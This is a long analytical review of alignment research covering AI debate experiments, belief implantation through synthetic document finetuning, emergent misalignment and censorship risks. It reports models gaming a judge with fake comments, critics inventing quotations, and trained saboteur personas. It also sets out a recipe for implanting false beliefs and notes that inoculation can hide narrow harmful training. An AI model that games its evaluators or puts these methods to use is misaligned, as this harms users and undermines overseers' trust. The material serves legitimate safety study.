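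Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. To overturn the majority, a critic would have to discredit a quarter of the favourable studies, so $\rho = 4$. A proof with 100 necessary steps has $\rho = 100$. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, there could always be exactly one wrong step, and the proof would always fail. Bob can therefore defeat such a proof by giving each step a 99% probability of being right, even when the proof is correct. The procedure rejects fragile arguments because it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones. This keeps $q$ low but also lowers $p$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find this reasonable where people's judgements are imprecise anyway, but it's a serious restriction in mathematics, where long chains of necessary steps are normal.

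The guarantees are also weak in practice. For an argument $d$ levels deep, honest Alice's expected payoff is at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$. With $\rho = 4$ and five levels, that is 1/4,096, while the final check alone can change her payoff by as much as 1, so a training algorithm would have to detect a small signal in a lot of noise. The bound on Bob's computation contains the factor $2^{3q}$, where $q$ here is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is about 4,000 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten. Three of the co-authors also found an error in the first version of the proof, in its definition of stability, and corrected it in the July 2026 version.

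In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models this way on questions about long texts, but the models learned almost nothing. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover's average reward stayed near or below zero, and the prover hardly changed from the starting model. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou conclude that there is a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and what reinforcement learning can teach. Their evidence is too thin for that conclusion, because the models were very small by current standards (1 to 8 billion parameters), the debates were shallow, and none of the tests involved a hidden flaw.

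### Debates about a story the judge has not read

In the early experiments with text, which Julian Michael describes in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, debaters read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, and a judge who hadn't read it chose between two answers to a question about it. Debaters could quote the story, and the system certified that their quotations were genuine. The experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, which is the right one half the time. A judge who guesses, or who always believes the consultant, will be right 50% of the time.

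Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns didn't help judges with such questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) used longer debates between people, and judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% with consultancy. GPT-4 was not yet a good enough debater to produce the same benefit.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) showed in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that debate between language models can help judges answer more accurately. Human judges reached 88% accuracy and model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% for judges who heard no arguments. Judges also became more accurate when the debaters on both sides were made more persuasive, for example by having them write 16 versions of each argument and keep the one most likely to win. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play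 Improves Judge Accuracy*, likewise found that training models to win debates made judges more accurate. They found no such improvement from training consultants, which argue without an opponent, to be persuasive.

### Why an opponent changes the result

The same model can be a nearly symmetric tool on its own and favour the truth when it faces a copy of itself. A simple model shows how. Suppose an advocate's chance of convincing the judge depends on skill, $s$, and on how much the evidence helps the true side and hurts the false one, $t$. Then

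$$p = \sigma(s + t), \qquad q = \sigma(s - t), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

As skill grows, both rates approach 100% and the gap between them closes. In a debate between equally skilled sides, the judge weighs one case against the other, skill cancels, and the true side wins with probability

$$\sigma\big((s + t) - (s - t)\big) = \sigma(2t).$$

With $t = 0.5$ and two levels of skill, this gives:

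| | Moderate skill ($s = 1$) | High skill ($s = 3$) |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided success with a true claim | 82% | 97% |
| One-sided success with a false claim | 62% | 92% |
| Judge is right after consultancy | 60% | 52% |
| Judge is right after debate | 73% | 73% |

In this model, more skill makes consultancy worse and leaves debate unchanged. Khan and colleagues found that skill improved debate, which would make sense if skilled debaters also find better quotations, so that $t$ rises along with $s$. The two sides' skill doesn't cancel out if it helps the false side more than the true one, for instance because the judge can't detect invented evidence, or if one side always has the last word.

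Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose comparing debate with rival procedures by their agent score difference, which is how much a procedure rewards telling the truth over deceiving. This measure is similar to the truth advantage, and it can compare procedures that have nothing else in common.

### Sincerity and truth

A debater who has read the story and has to defend the wrong answer usually knows it is wrong, so the true side's advantage in these experiments could come partly from sincerity. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* helps to separate the effect of sincerity from that of truth, because it tested models on subjective questions, which have no correct answer. It found that models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold, although in direct comparisons the arguments against a model's own view received higher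 ratings for quality.

So sincerity can help a debater even where there is no truth to find. On questions of fact, it favours the truth only to the extent that the models' beliefs are already true. If two copies of a model share a mistaken belief, the copy assigned to defend the truth must argue insincerely, and if both can choose their side, neither will defend it. The premise of Irving and colleagues is about lies, so it gives no protection against an error that both debaters believe.

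### When the judge can see the whole problem

A judge who hasn't read the story may benefit from debate simply because the debaters supply quotations. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests whether debate also helps when nothing is hidden from the judge, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles whose answers a computer can check. A stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In debate, a critic, another copy of the stronger model, could agree or disagree with the solution before the judge decided. In consultancy there was no critic. No model had to defend an answer it judged incorrect, so consultancy was harder for debate to beat here than in the story experiments.

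The table gives the change in the judge's score. The score weights performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The last column shows how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

| Debater and judge | Task | Score, debate against consultancy | Judge checked for itself: consultancy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
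| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

Debate clearly helped in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain in the first pairing fell to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues explain that debate helps only when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge treats the critic's objection as a claim to check. The gpt-oss and smaller Qwen judges mostly summarised what the critic had said.

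Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and both failed in the other two, so the data can't show which matters. The successful pairings also used the most capable models. In a later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues added mathematics problems and described the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge. Five pairings are too few to choose between these explanations.

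In the successful pairings, debate led judges to approve 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the incorrect solutions and to reject hardly any more of the correct ones. This is the right error to reduce in training, because approving a wrong answer teaches the model to produce more like it. When critics were wrong, they had mostly endorsed incorrect solutions, as one would expect when a model checks the work of its own copy.

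Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the successful pairings, leaving out the rebuttals changed at most 6% of the verdicts. Omitting them would save computation, but the experiment therefore supports the value of a second opinion more than the theory of debate, in which successive turns narrow a dispute down to something the judge can check.

### People and weaker models as judges

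Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied judges who start with a wrong belief. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. Someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed, for example, will tend to believe that American policy on them in the 1970s was only about exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, one arguing for each statement, with three turns each of up to 100 words. About half of the 507 human participants began with a correct general belief about their subject, and the rest with a false one.

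Among people who read a debate, the share choosing the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while among those who had a consultant it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement within the debate group was statistically significant, but the final difference between the groups could easily be chance, because they were small (92 and 80 people, judging by the percentages). The debate group also started unusually low, so some of its rise may come from unlucky first guesses.

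Even taken at face value, 57.6% is far below the 88% that Khan and colleagues reported for human judges. One likely reason is that the judges behind the lower figure had no certified quotations. They read short statements about unfamiliar subjects and couldn't check what either side said.

Some model judges improved after debate and others got worse. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79%, a drop that just missed statistical significance. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The title therefore overstates the case against model judges. Models that already knew most of the answers had little to gain, and the smallest ones probably couldn't follow the arguments.

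Carro and colleagues also instructed models to start with a true or a false general belief. Debate then made Claude Sonnet 4 hold slightly more firmly to the assigned belief. Accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when the belief was true and fell from 13% to 8% when it was false. This is weak evidence about real beliefs, because the researchers told the model both to stay in character and to change its mind if it heard strong reasons.

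Groups of human judges did better than individuals. When several people voted after reading a debate and their votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Panels of identical models gained nothing from voting, and discussion tended to favour the majority whether or not it was right. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so they don't meet the independence condition in Condorcet's jury theorem.

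### Training models through debate

Tests on finished models show how debate works when nobody has optimised the arguments against the judge. Training does optimise them this way. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They compared Alice alone, Alice with Bob as her critic, and a version in which the official answers set the reward. The judge never saw the official answers, which otherwise served only to measure the results.

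On her own, Alice soon learned to fool the judge by inserting comments made to look like the judge's. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions contained them. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that, and the judge's verdicts remained about as reliable as before. Training on the official answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and Alice's peak on her own. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points, because without an answer key nobody can tell when to stop training.

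They also instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Training soon overrode the instruction, with or without Bob, probably because solving the problem was the easiest way to convince the judge. That's encouraging for the premise, but the deception came from a prompt, and deception learned in training might be harder to remove.

The results depended on limiting Bob to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, his critiques kept getting longer and he won almost every debate, because length impressed the judge. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will normally teach models to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. When they weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and keeping its answers under fifty words, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solutions and the judge often believed them. A rebuttal from Alice helped considerably with this weaker judge but had made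 no difference with the stronger one.

Wells and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in a similar experiment. According to Kenton and colleagues, the experiment used debate to train a Qwen model on easier mathematics problems with a weaker judge. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy. The model could already solve most of them, so Wells and colleagues had to handicap it by cutting its reasoning short.

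Bob's incentives were part of the difficulty in the Gemini experiment too. One version of his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, but he was rewarded only when Alice lost, and by the end of training he rarely conceded. Kenton and colleagues therefore tried rewarding him for leading the judge to the correct verdict, but he learned very slowly. He learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when that was his only task. Bob could recognise the truth well before he could convince a weaker judge of it, and Kenton and colleagues think convincing the judge was considerably harder to learn than pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots.

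## Whether alignment training serves any target equally well

The rules of AI debate are supposed to favour true answers whoever runs the training. Most other alignment methods have no such rules. The developer chooses a target, and the method moves the model towards it. A simple argument then suggests that these methods are symmetric tools:

1. An alignment method takes its target as an input.
2. It works as well for a false or oppressive target as for a true or good one.
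3. Improving the method therefore helps whoever chooses the target.

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, make a case of this kind and warn that alignment researchers are unintentionally building a "Censor's Toolkit". They note that the usual definition of alignment leaves open whose intentions and values count. They are concerned with deliberate misuse by governments and the companies that train the largest models. Since societies disagree about where free speech ends, they count a use as misuse only if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge the decision.

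Alignment methods take their targets as inputs, since a reward can be any score and a system prompt any instruction. Only experiments can settle whether the methods work equally well for every target. Ball and Hackemann call the methods "purpose-agnostic", but their argument supports only the weaker claim that nothing in the methods guarantees a good outcome. Suppose a method succeeded with 90% of good targets and 50% of bad ones. It would not guarantee a good outcome, and a censor could still use it, but good targets would succeed nearly twice as often. Documented misuse proves that bad targets can succeed. To learn whether they succeed as often and as easily as good ones, researchers have to run the same method with each kind of target and compare the results.

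### Three points of control

Before pre-training begins, developers filter the text a model will learn from. They remove duplicates, personal information, adult sites and low-quality pages. Some filters are rules, such as a list of banned words or blocked websites, and others are classifiers, which are models trained to score each page. A censor can add the name of a massacre to the banned words. Removing a viewpoint is harder and takes a classifier, because people can express the same view in many different words. Filtering requires control of the whole training process and the money to repeat it, but it has the deepest effect, because a model can't state a fact it never read unless later training or the conversation supplies it.

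According to a 2024 Financial Times report cited by Ball and Hackemann, Chinese companies first remove "problematic" information and compile keywords that violate "core socialist values". Censoring public text can also affect models whose developers never meant to censor anything. Western models give guarded answers on some subjects when users write in Simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government has shaped so much of the available text in that script.

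Post-training offers more precise control. Developers who train on people's preferences can pick annotators who share the desired outlook and brief them carefully. Developers can also train on written principles, which requires no annotators. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method, a model criticises and revises answers according to a list of principles, and the resulting preferences guide reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment, the model learns to reason about a written policy before it answers. Ball and Hackemann think these methods are easier to misuse than annotation, because a developer can change the target by editing a document and retraining. The change persists in the weights, though further training can remove it and users can sometimes get around it. China's internet regulator reportedly makes companies prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a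 model's answers are "safe", plus 5,000 to 10,000 that it must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

Once a model is in use, its operator can rewrite the system prompt in minutes, without special expertise. Operators also run separate classifiers that block a request or an answer. Neither changes what the model has learned. When the Chinese model Yi-large wrote an answer critical of Xi Jinping, Financial Times journalists saw a filter of this kind replace it with a refusal.

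Ball and Hackemann rate the three kinds of method as follows.

| | Data filtering | Post-training | System prompts and output filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Pre-training process | Model weights | Running service |
| Computing cost | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Expertise needed | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of change | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
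| Depth of change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

These are two researchers' judgements, not measurements. The trade-off between cost and depth applies to good targets as well as bad ones, since a safety rule in a system prompt is as shallow as a censorship rule placed there. The access row matters more for the claim that better methods help whoever chooses the target, because better data filtering helps the few organisations that can train a large model from scratch, while a better output filter helps everyone who runs such a model.

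### Why not stop the research

Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue. They cite reported cases of suicide that they attribute to missing or faulty alignment, the help that unprotected models could give to criminals and terrorists, and the greater damage a badly aligned model could do as people supervise it less. These are reasons to think that the benefits of alignment research outweigh the misuse, but they don't answer the argument that alignment training serves any target equally well.

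One opposing view that Ball and Hackemann consider is that researchers should stop this work, because adults can decide for themselves what to read, and nobody expects Microsoft to inspect every document written in Word. Jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, would then be worth keeping for the same reason as the private networks that let people evade internet censorship. This is uncomfortable for alignment research, because making safeguards harder to break hinders dissidents as well as criminals. Ball and Hackemann accept the tension, but they don't think it outweighs the harm that unaligned models can do.

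The other view is that Ball and Hackemann exaggerate, because governments can ban a foreign model, as China does, and in democracies the courts and laws such as the European Union's AI Act restrain manipulation. Ball and Hackemann answer that laws need states willing and able to enforce them, and that in the United States the First Amendment may even protect a company that slants its own model. They don't answer the point about bans. A good reply is that a ban is obvious to everyone and deprives the country of a useful product, while an aligned model lets a government keep the product, and users may never notice what is missing.

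Their own remedies are outside audits, standard tests for censorship and political bias that need no cooperation from the developer, competition between models, and better education for users and researchers. All of these act on the people who choose the targets or the people who live with the results, so they would be worth having even if training turned out to serve every target equally well.

### Teaching a model something false

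Pre-training might already favour the truth a little, because true statements agree with one another while mistakes differ. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The measure was the correct solution's share of the probability,

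$$\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)},$$

where the sum covers every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced for that problem. A model that merely reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%.

When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, modestly favoured the truth, scoring 59%, while smaller ones showed no preference for it. When all the errors followed one consistent false rule, training gave the truth no advantage, and models of every size scored between 43.5% and 48.8%. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter. Training did favour the truth over a different false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in each solution, so consistency can't be the whole explanation. These models are also thousands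 of times smaller than commercial ones. Still, the result weakens the hope that lies will fail because they have to fit the rest of a model's training data, since a censor can supply many documents that are consistent with each other.

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, showed how to do this to a finished model:

1. Write a detailed description of a world in which the false claim is true.
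2. Have a language model extract the key facts and think of documents that might mention them, such as news articles, textbooks and scientific papers.
3. Have it write tens of thousands of these documents and revise them to make them more realistic and consistent.
4. Train the target model on the documents as if they were ordinary pre-training text.

They said that a model believes a claim if it behaves consistently with that claim in a wide range of contexts. In most of their experiments, they trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on about 40,000 documents. The false claims ranged from invented news to the claim that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where a person is. The method worked for all but the most implausible claims. After training on documents describing gravity as weakening with the cube of distance, the model used the cube law to solve physics problems. But when it was given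 descriptions of both laws and asked which was real, it picked the correct one.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deep such beliefs go. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, into Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They checked whether the belief carried over to other tasks by, for example, asking a model that believed cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They checked whether the belief survived a challenge by telling the model it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, or by having another model argue against the belief for four turns. Finally, they used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and predict whether it represents a statement as true.

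System prompts changed what the model did, but the belief usually collapsed when challenged. The effects of directly editing particular weights mostly didn't carry over to other tasks. Training on synthetic documents passed all three tests, except with the most absurd facts. Slocum and colleagues then ran a stricter probing test, in which they put 20 false and 20 true facts into a smaller model and looked for any single pattern that would separate the false ones from real knowledge.

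| Kind of false fact | Example | Did the strict probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Never |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Plausible technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes |
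| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

Slocum and colleagues point out that the probe's detection doesn't prove disbelief. The synthetic documents used words of surprise unusually often, and the probe may have detected that instead.

A reasoning model kept its implanted beliefs even when it reasoned for up to about 1,200 tokens, and it changed sides partway through an answer at most 10% of the time. Slocum and colleagues also put a notice at the top of every training document saying that it was written to make models believe something false. The notice weakened belief in the absurd facts but hardly affected the others, although the model could easily identify the documents as false when asked. Training the model on conversations where an instruction told it to pretend that the false facts were true did prevent it from believing them.

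Some false facts are therefore harder to implant than others, but plausibility explains the difference better than truth does. The probability that the untrained model gave to the false answer predicted how well implantation would work, accounting for around 60% of the variation on most measures. For events after the model's training data ended, Slocum and colleagues had picked surprising true events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria. The model often gave a higher initial probability to the false version, in which the event never happened. A true but astonishing discovery should be as hard to implant as an absurd falsehood. Neither team compared surprising truths with equally surprising falsehoods, which would separate the effect of truth from that of plausibility. For now, the evidence supports the view that implantation works better for claims the model already rates as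 likely, which favours the truth only where those ratings are accurate.

The cost is low in any case. Forty thousand documents of about 500 tokens each come to 20 million tokens, which cost about $80 to generate with Claude 3.5 Haiku and $16 with a cheaper model, not counting training. For the more plausible facts, far fewer documents worked about as well if the model was trained on each one more times. For one absurd fact, however, cutting the number to 2,000 lowered belief from 80% to 50%.

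Slocum and colleagues taught a model the false claim that the drug Relyvrio, for the nerve disease ALS, had done very well in trials and won unanimous approval. As a side effect, the model also brought up the drug in answer to general questions about rare diseases. This probably happened because training on thousands of documents about any one subject, true or false, tends to make a model mention that subject too often. Adding ordinary web pages to the training data and a prefix to the synthetic documents removed most of the effect.

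Training a model toward a false target can also serve a good aim. Wang and colleagues trained a model on wrong instructions for making dangerous things, including a petrol bomb made from orange juice and baking soda. When they used a jailbreak to get past its refusals, it nearly always gave the wrong instructions. A training method that could only install true beliefs could not provide this safeguard.

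### Bad training that spreads

Training a model on a bad target does more harm if it also damages the rest of the model's behaviour. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found such damage by accident, as they report in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They had trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also gave alarming answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, where the original model gave none. It said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and suggested a contract killing to someone who was tired of her husband. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

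Their controls point to intent as the cause. The effect did not appear after training on secure code, or after training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. The effect also doesn't depend on code. Betley and colleagues asked a model with an "evil" system prompt to continue sequences of numbers, and the results often included numbers such as 666 and 911. Training another model on these sequences without the prompt produced some misalignment, mostly on questions that resembled the training data in format.

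OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) provides the most direct comparison of good and bad targets. It reports training GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect advice in several fields, including health, law and car maintenance. The incorrect advice caused broad misalignment and the correct advice did not. Only the target changed, as a test of the symmetry argument requires, so the broad misalignment was a side effect of training towards the bad target.

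Training a model on harmful or flawed data can make it much less honest. According to *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to about 41% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) found that models became substantially more dishonest when only 1% to 5% of their training data was flawed, even where the flaws were subtle.

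One explanation is that models learn from human writing which behaviours tend to go together in a person. Someone who quietly sabotages a customer's code is probably untrustworthy in other ways, so the easiest way for a model to learn to write such code is to become more like that kind of person. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this. It identifies a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that exist before the bad training and are common to four unrelated subjects. Blocking these directions during training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to an untouched model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. With a fixed amount of bad data, misalignment also grew when the data covered more subjects, so training a model to mislead people about many things at once may make it more broadly misaligned.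 *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the cause as contested.

It also reports that the measured rate of misalignment shifts substantially when different judges score the same answers, or when the same judge uses a different threshold. Some of what looks like malice may also be a general loss of ability. *Persona Features* found that the effects of training on bad advice spread widely when researchers had generated the advice to be wrong. The effects of training on ordinary human mistakes spread only if the model had become somewhat incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with.

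The control with requested insecure code is the result most relevant to a censor. If the damage depends on the intent implied by the training data, an oppressive target may cause little damage when the data presents it as decent behaviour. Training documents could describe a refusal to discuss a massacre as respect for the dead or as helping to keep public order. None of these experiments tested this. The penalty in them falls on targets that human writing associates with bad character, so harmful policies with respectable defenders, of which there are many, may escape it.

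### Grok's prompt changes

In 2025 Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with from Grok, his company xAI's model, on subjects including birth rates, left-wing violence and non-binary genders. Ball and Hackemann report that Grok's tone soon changed, apparently because of changes to its system prompt. The effects went well beyond those subjects: after updates that included an instruction to be more "politically incorrect", Grok gave antisemitic answers, praised Hitler and denied the Holocaust's death toll. At another point it promoted the conspiracy theory of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Ball and Hackemann see this as deliberate promotion of Musk's agenda, while xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt.

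This looks like emergent misalignment, although the changes were apparently to the prompt and not to the weights. People who describe themselves as politically incorrect write about many subjects, some of them in ugly ways, so the phrase may have led the model to imitate their general way of writing. The case is good evidence that crude steering can backfire in public, but weak evidence that bad targets fail in general, because it has no control and the vagueness of the instruction may have mattered more than its purpose. An instruction to refuse all questions about one event contains nothing that would prompt a model to praise Hitler. In Ball and Hackemann's account, the filter on Yi-large hid criticism of Xi without any comparable side effect.

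### Omissions and values

Training a model to assert something false puts it in conflict with other facts. A model trained to use an inverse cube law of gravity will get the planets' orbits wrong, and somebody may notice. Training a model to omit a fact doesn't create this conflict. A model can decline to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 and still be right about physics, cooking and Chinese geography, without making a false claim or a wrong prediction that would expose the omission.

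Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tested Chinese open models with 90 questions on politically sensitive subjects. The models often refused, changed the subject or said something false, but they sometimes answered correctly, so post-training had changed what they usually said without removing the facts. Someone may therefore recover the truth later, but that does little for ordinary users, who ask once and believe the answer. Training towards a good target is no more durable, because a model trained to refuse requests for help making weapons still has the dangerous knowledge.

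Values are a different case, because no observation of the world can contradict them. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) used a single training procedure to give three small open models 11 different characters. For each character, the researchers wrote roughly ten first-person statements. A larger model answered in character, and the smaller model learned to prefer those answers. The smaller model then trained on 12,000 more texts in which it had described its own character or talked to a copy of itself. The characters included a loving one, one that put the flourishing of humanity first, and a saboteur that hid malice in apparently helpful advice.

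The procedure worked for all of the characters, including the malicious one. It had little or no effect on general ability, and the new characters were harder to dislodge than characters created by a system prompt. The models also became more alike, with the average correlation between their rankings of about 150 character traits rising from 0.44 before training to 0.87 afterwards. For values, this is the closest thing to a test that keeps the method the same and changes the target, and training towards the malicious target had no obvious extra drawback. But Maiya and colleagues did not set out to compare good values with bad ones, and the models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters.

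Their result is consistent with emergent misalignment. The spread of bad behaviour is a problem for someone who wants a model to be bad in one respect and reliable in all others, but not for someone who wants a saboteur and is aiming for broad malice. Emergent misalignment therefore makes narrow bad targets harder to reach, and these include most of the bad behaviour a government or company would want from a commercial product.

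Political values seem to spread more mildly. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports on training with liberal or conservative conversations. The resulting shift faded as questions moved further from the training data, but it still affected a practical task that measured gender bias. Synthetic documents can also change behaviour in either direction. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that documents which merely discussed reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in a test) could make a model do it more or less, depending on their content. Anthropic trains Claude on synthetic documents that fit the principles it wants Claude to follow, and says this helps reduce misbehaviour in tests designed to tempt it. The technique that taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that gravity follows an inverse cube law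 can therefore also instil a commitment to honesty.

Values and facts are hard to separate in practice. A model trained to defend a government will eventually be asked whether soldiers shot at a crowd. If it can refuse to answer, the developer only has to train an omission, which adds little difficulty. If it has to deny the event, the developer must either instil a false belief, which may be harder because of what the model learned in pretraining, or train it to say things it represents as false, which looks more like the kind of dishonesty that spreads beyond the trained cases.

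### Whether the cost shrinks

Implanting false facts isn't getting harder as models grow. Wang and colleagues found that belief in absurd facts stayed roughly constant from Claude 3 Haiku to the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Slocum and colleagues found that belief stayed flat or rose with model size across models of 1 to 72 billion parameters. The method worked best on GPT-4.1, the most capable model they tested. Teaching a model about the technique beforehand didn't protect it. Slocum and colleagues warn that future models might learn to question their own beliefs during longer reasoning, which current training doesn't reward. All of these models are at least a year old, so the trend may have changed.

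Emergent misalignment shows the opposite trend. Betley and colleagues found almost none in weaker models, about 20% in GPT-4o and about 50% in GPT-4.1. On this evidence, training on a narrow bad target does more damage to a model's other behaviour when the model is more capable. More capable models may better understand what insecure code implies about the person who wrote it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several training schedules and found none that taught the narrow task as well with less damage elsewhere.

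Researchers have better ways of limiting the damage, and these would also help a censor. The simplest, inoculation prompting, adds a system prompt such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the bad training data and leaves it out when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), the narrow bad behaviour remained but the broad misalignment fell sharply. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) relays a likely explanation, that the prompt makes the bad behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model's general character less. It also describes a study in which a prompt told models that exploiting flaws in their tests was acceptable. The models kept doing so but no longer became misaligned in other ways.

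Inoculation is a safety measure for an honest developer whose data contains mistakes, but it also removes the main obstacle for a developer who wants one harmful behaviour in an otherwise pleasant model. Like a speaker tempted to lie, that developer must weigh the gain against the chance of exposure. If, hypothetically, the target is worth $1 million, training costs $50,000 and exposure would cost $10 million, the developer would lose money on average at a 20% chance of exposure but profit at 5%. Inoculation lowers that chance. Audits and competition between models, which Ball and Hackemann recommend, raise both the chance of exposure and its cost.

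Part of the obstacle remains. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that mixing in good data, retraining on good data afterwards and inoculation prompting can each leave the misalignment in place but hidden, so that it returns when a prompt resembles the training data. Earlier work reported that inoculation prompting reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%, but some of that misalignment may have been hidden rather than removed. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to achieve the same protection with about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, but the misalignment still spread.

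Good training beforehand doesn't protect a model against bad training later. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models that had read more about well-behaved AI during pre-training started out better behaved, but after training on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, their answers were as extreme as the other models' answers. In the other direction, *Persona Features* reports that 200 good examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, at least as far as its tests could detect. In both cases the last person to train the model had the most influence over it, whatever their aims.

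## Rewards from approval and rewards from checkable results

After choosing a target, a developer has to choose how to reward answers. With approval-based rewards, an answer is rewarded if a person likes it, or if a second model predicts that people would. A checkable reward depends on a test, such as running a proof checker or comparing a prediction with what later happens. The choice matters most when the target is truth, because raters can't reward truth they don't recognise. In experiments so far, training on approval has made false answers more convincing, while training on checkable rewards has mostly avoided this on questions the tests cover.

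### How a small bias in the ratings grows

The model that stands in for human raters, called a reward model, usually learns from comparisons, in which people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. It gives each answer $y$ a score $r(y)$ such that

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the simple model of debate.

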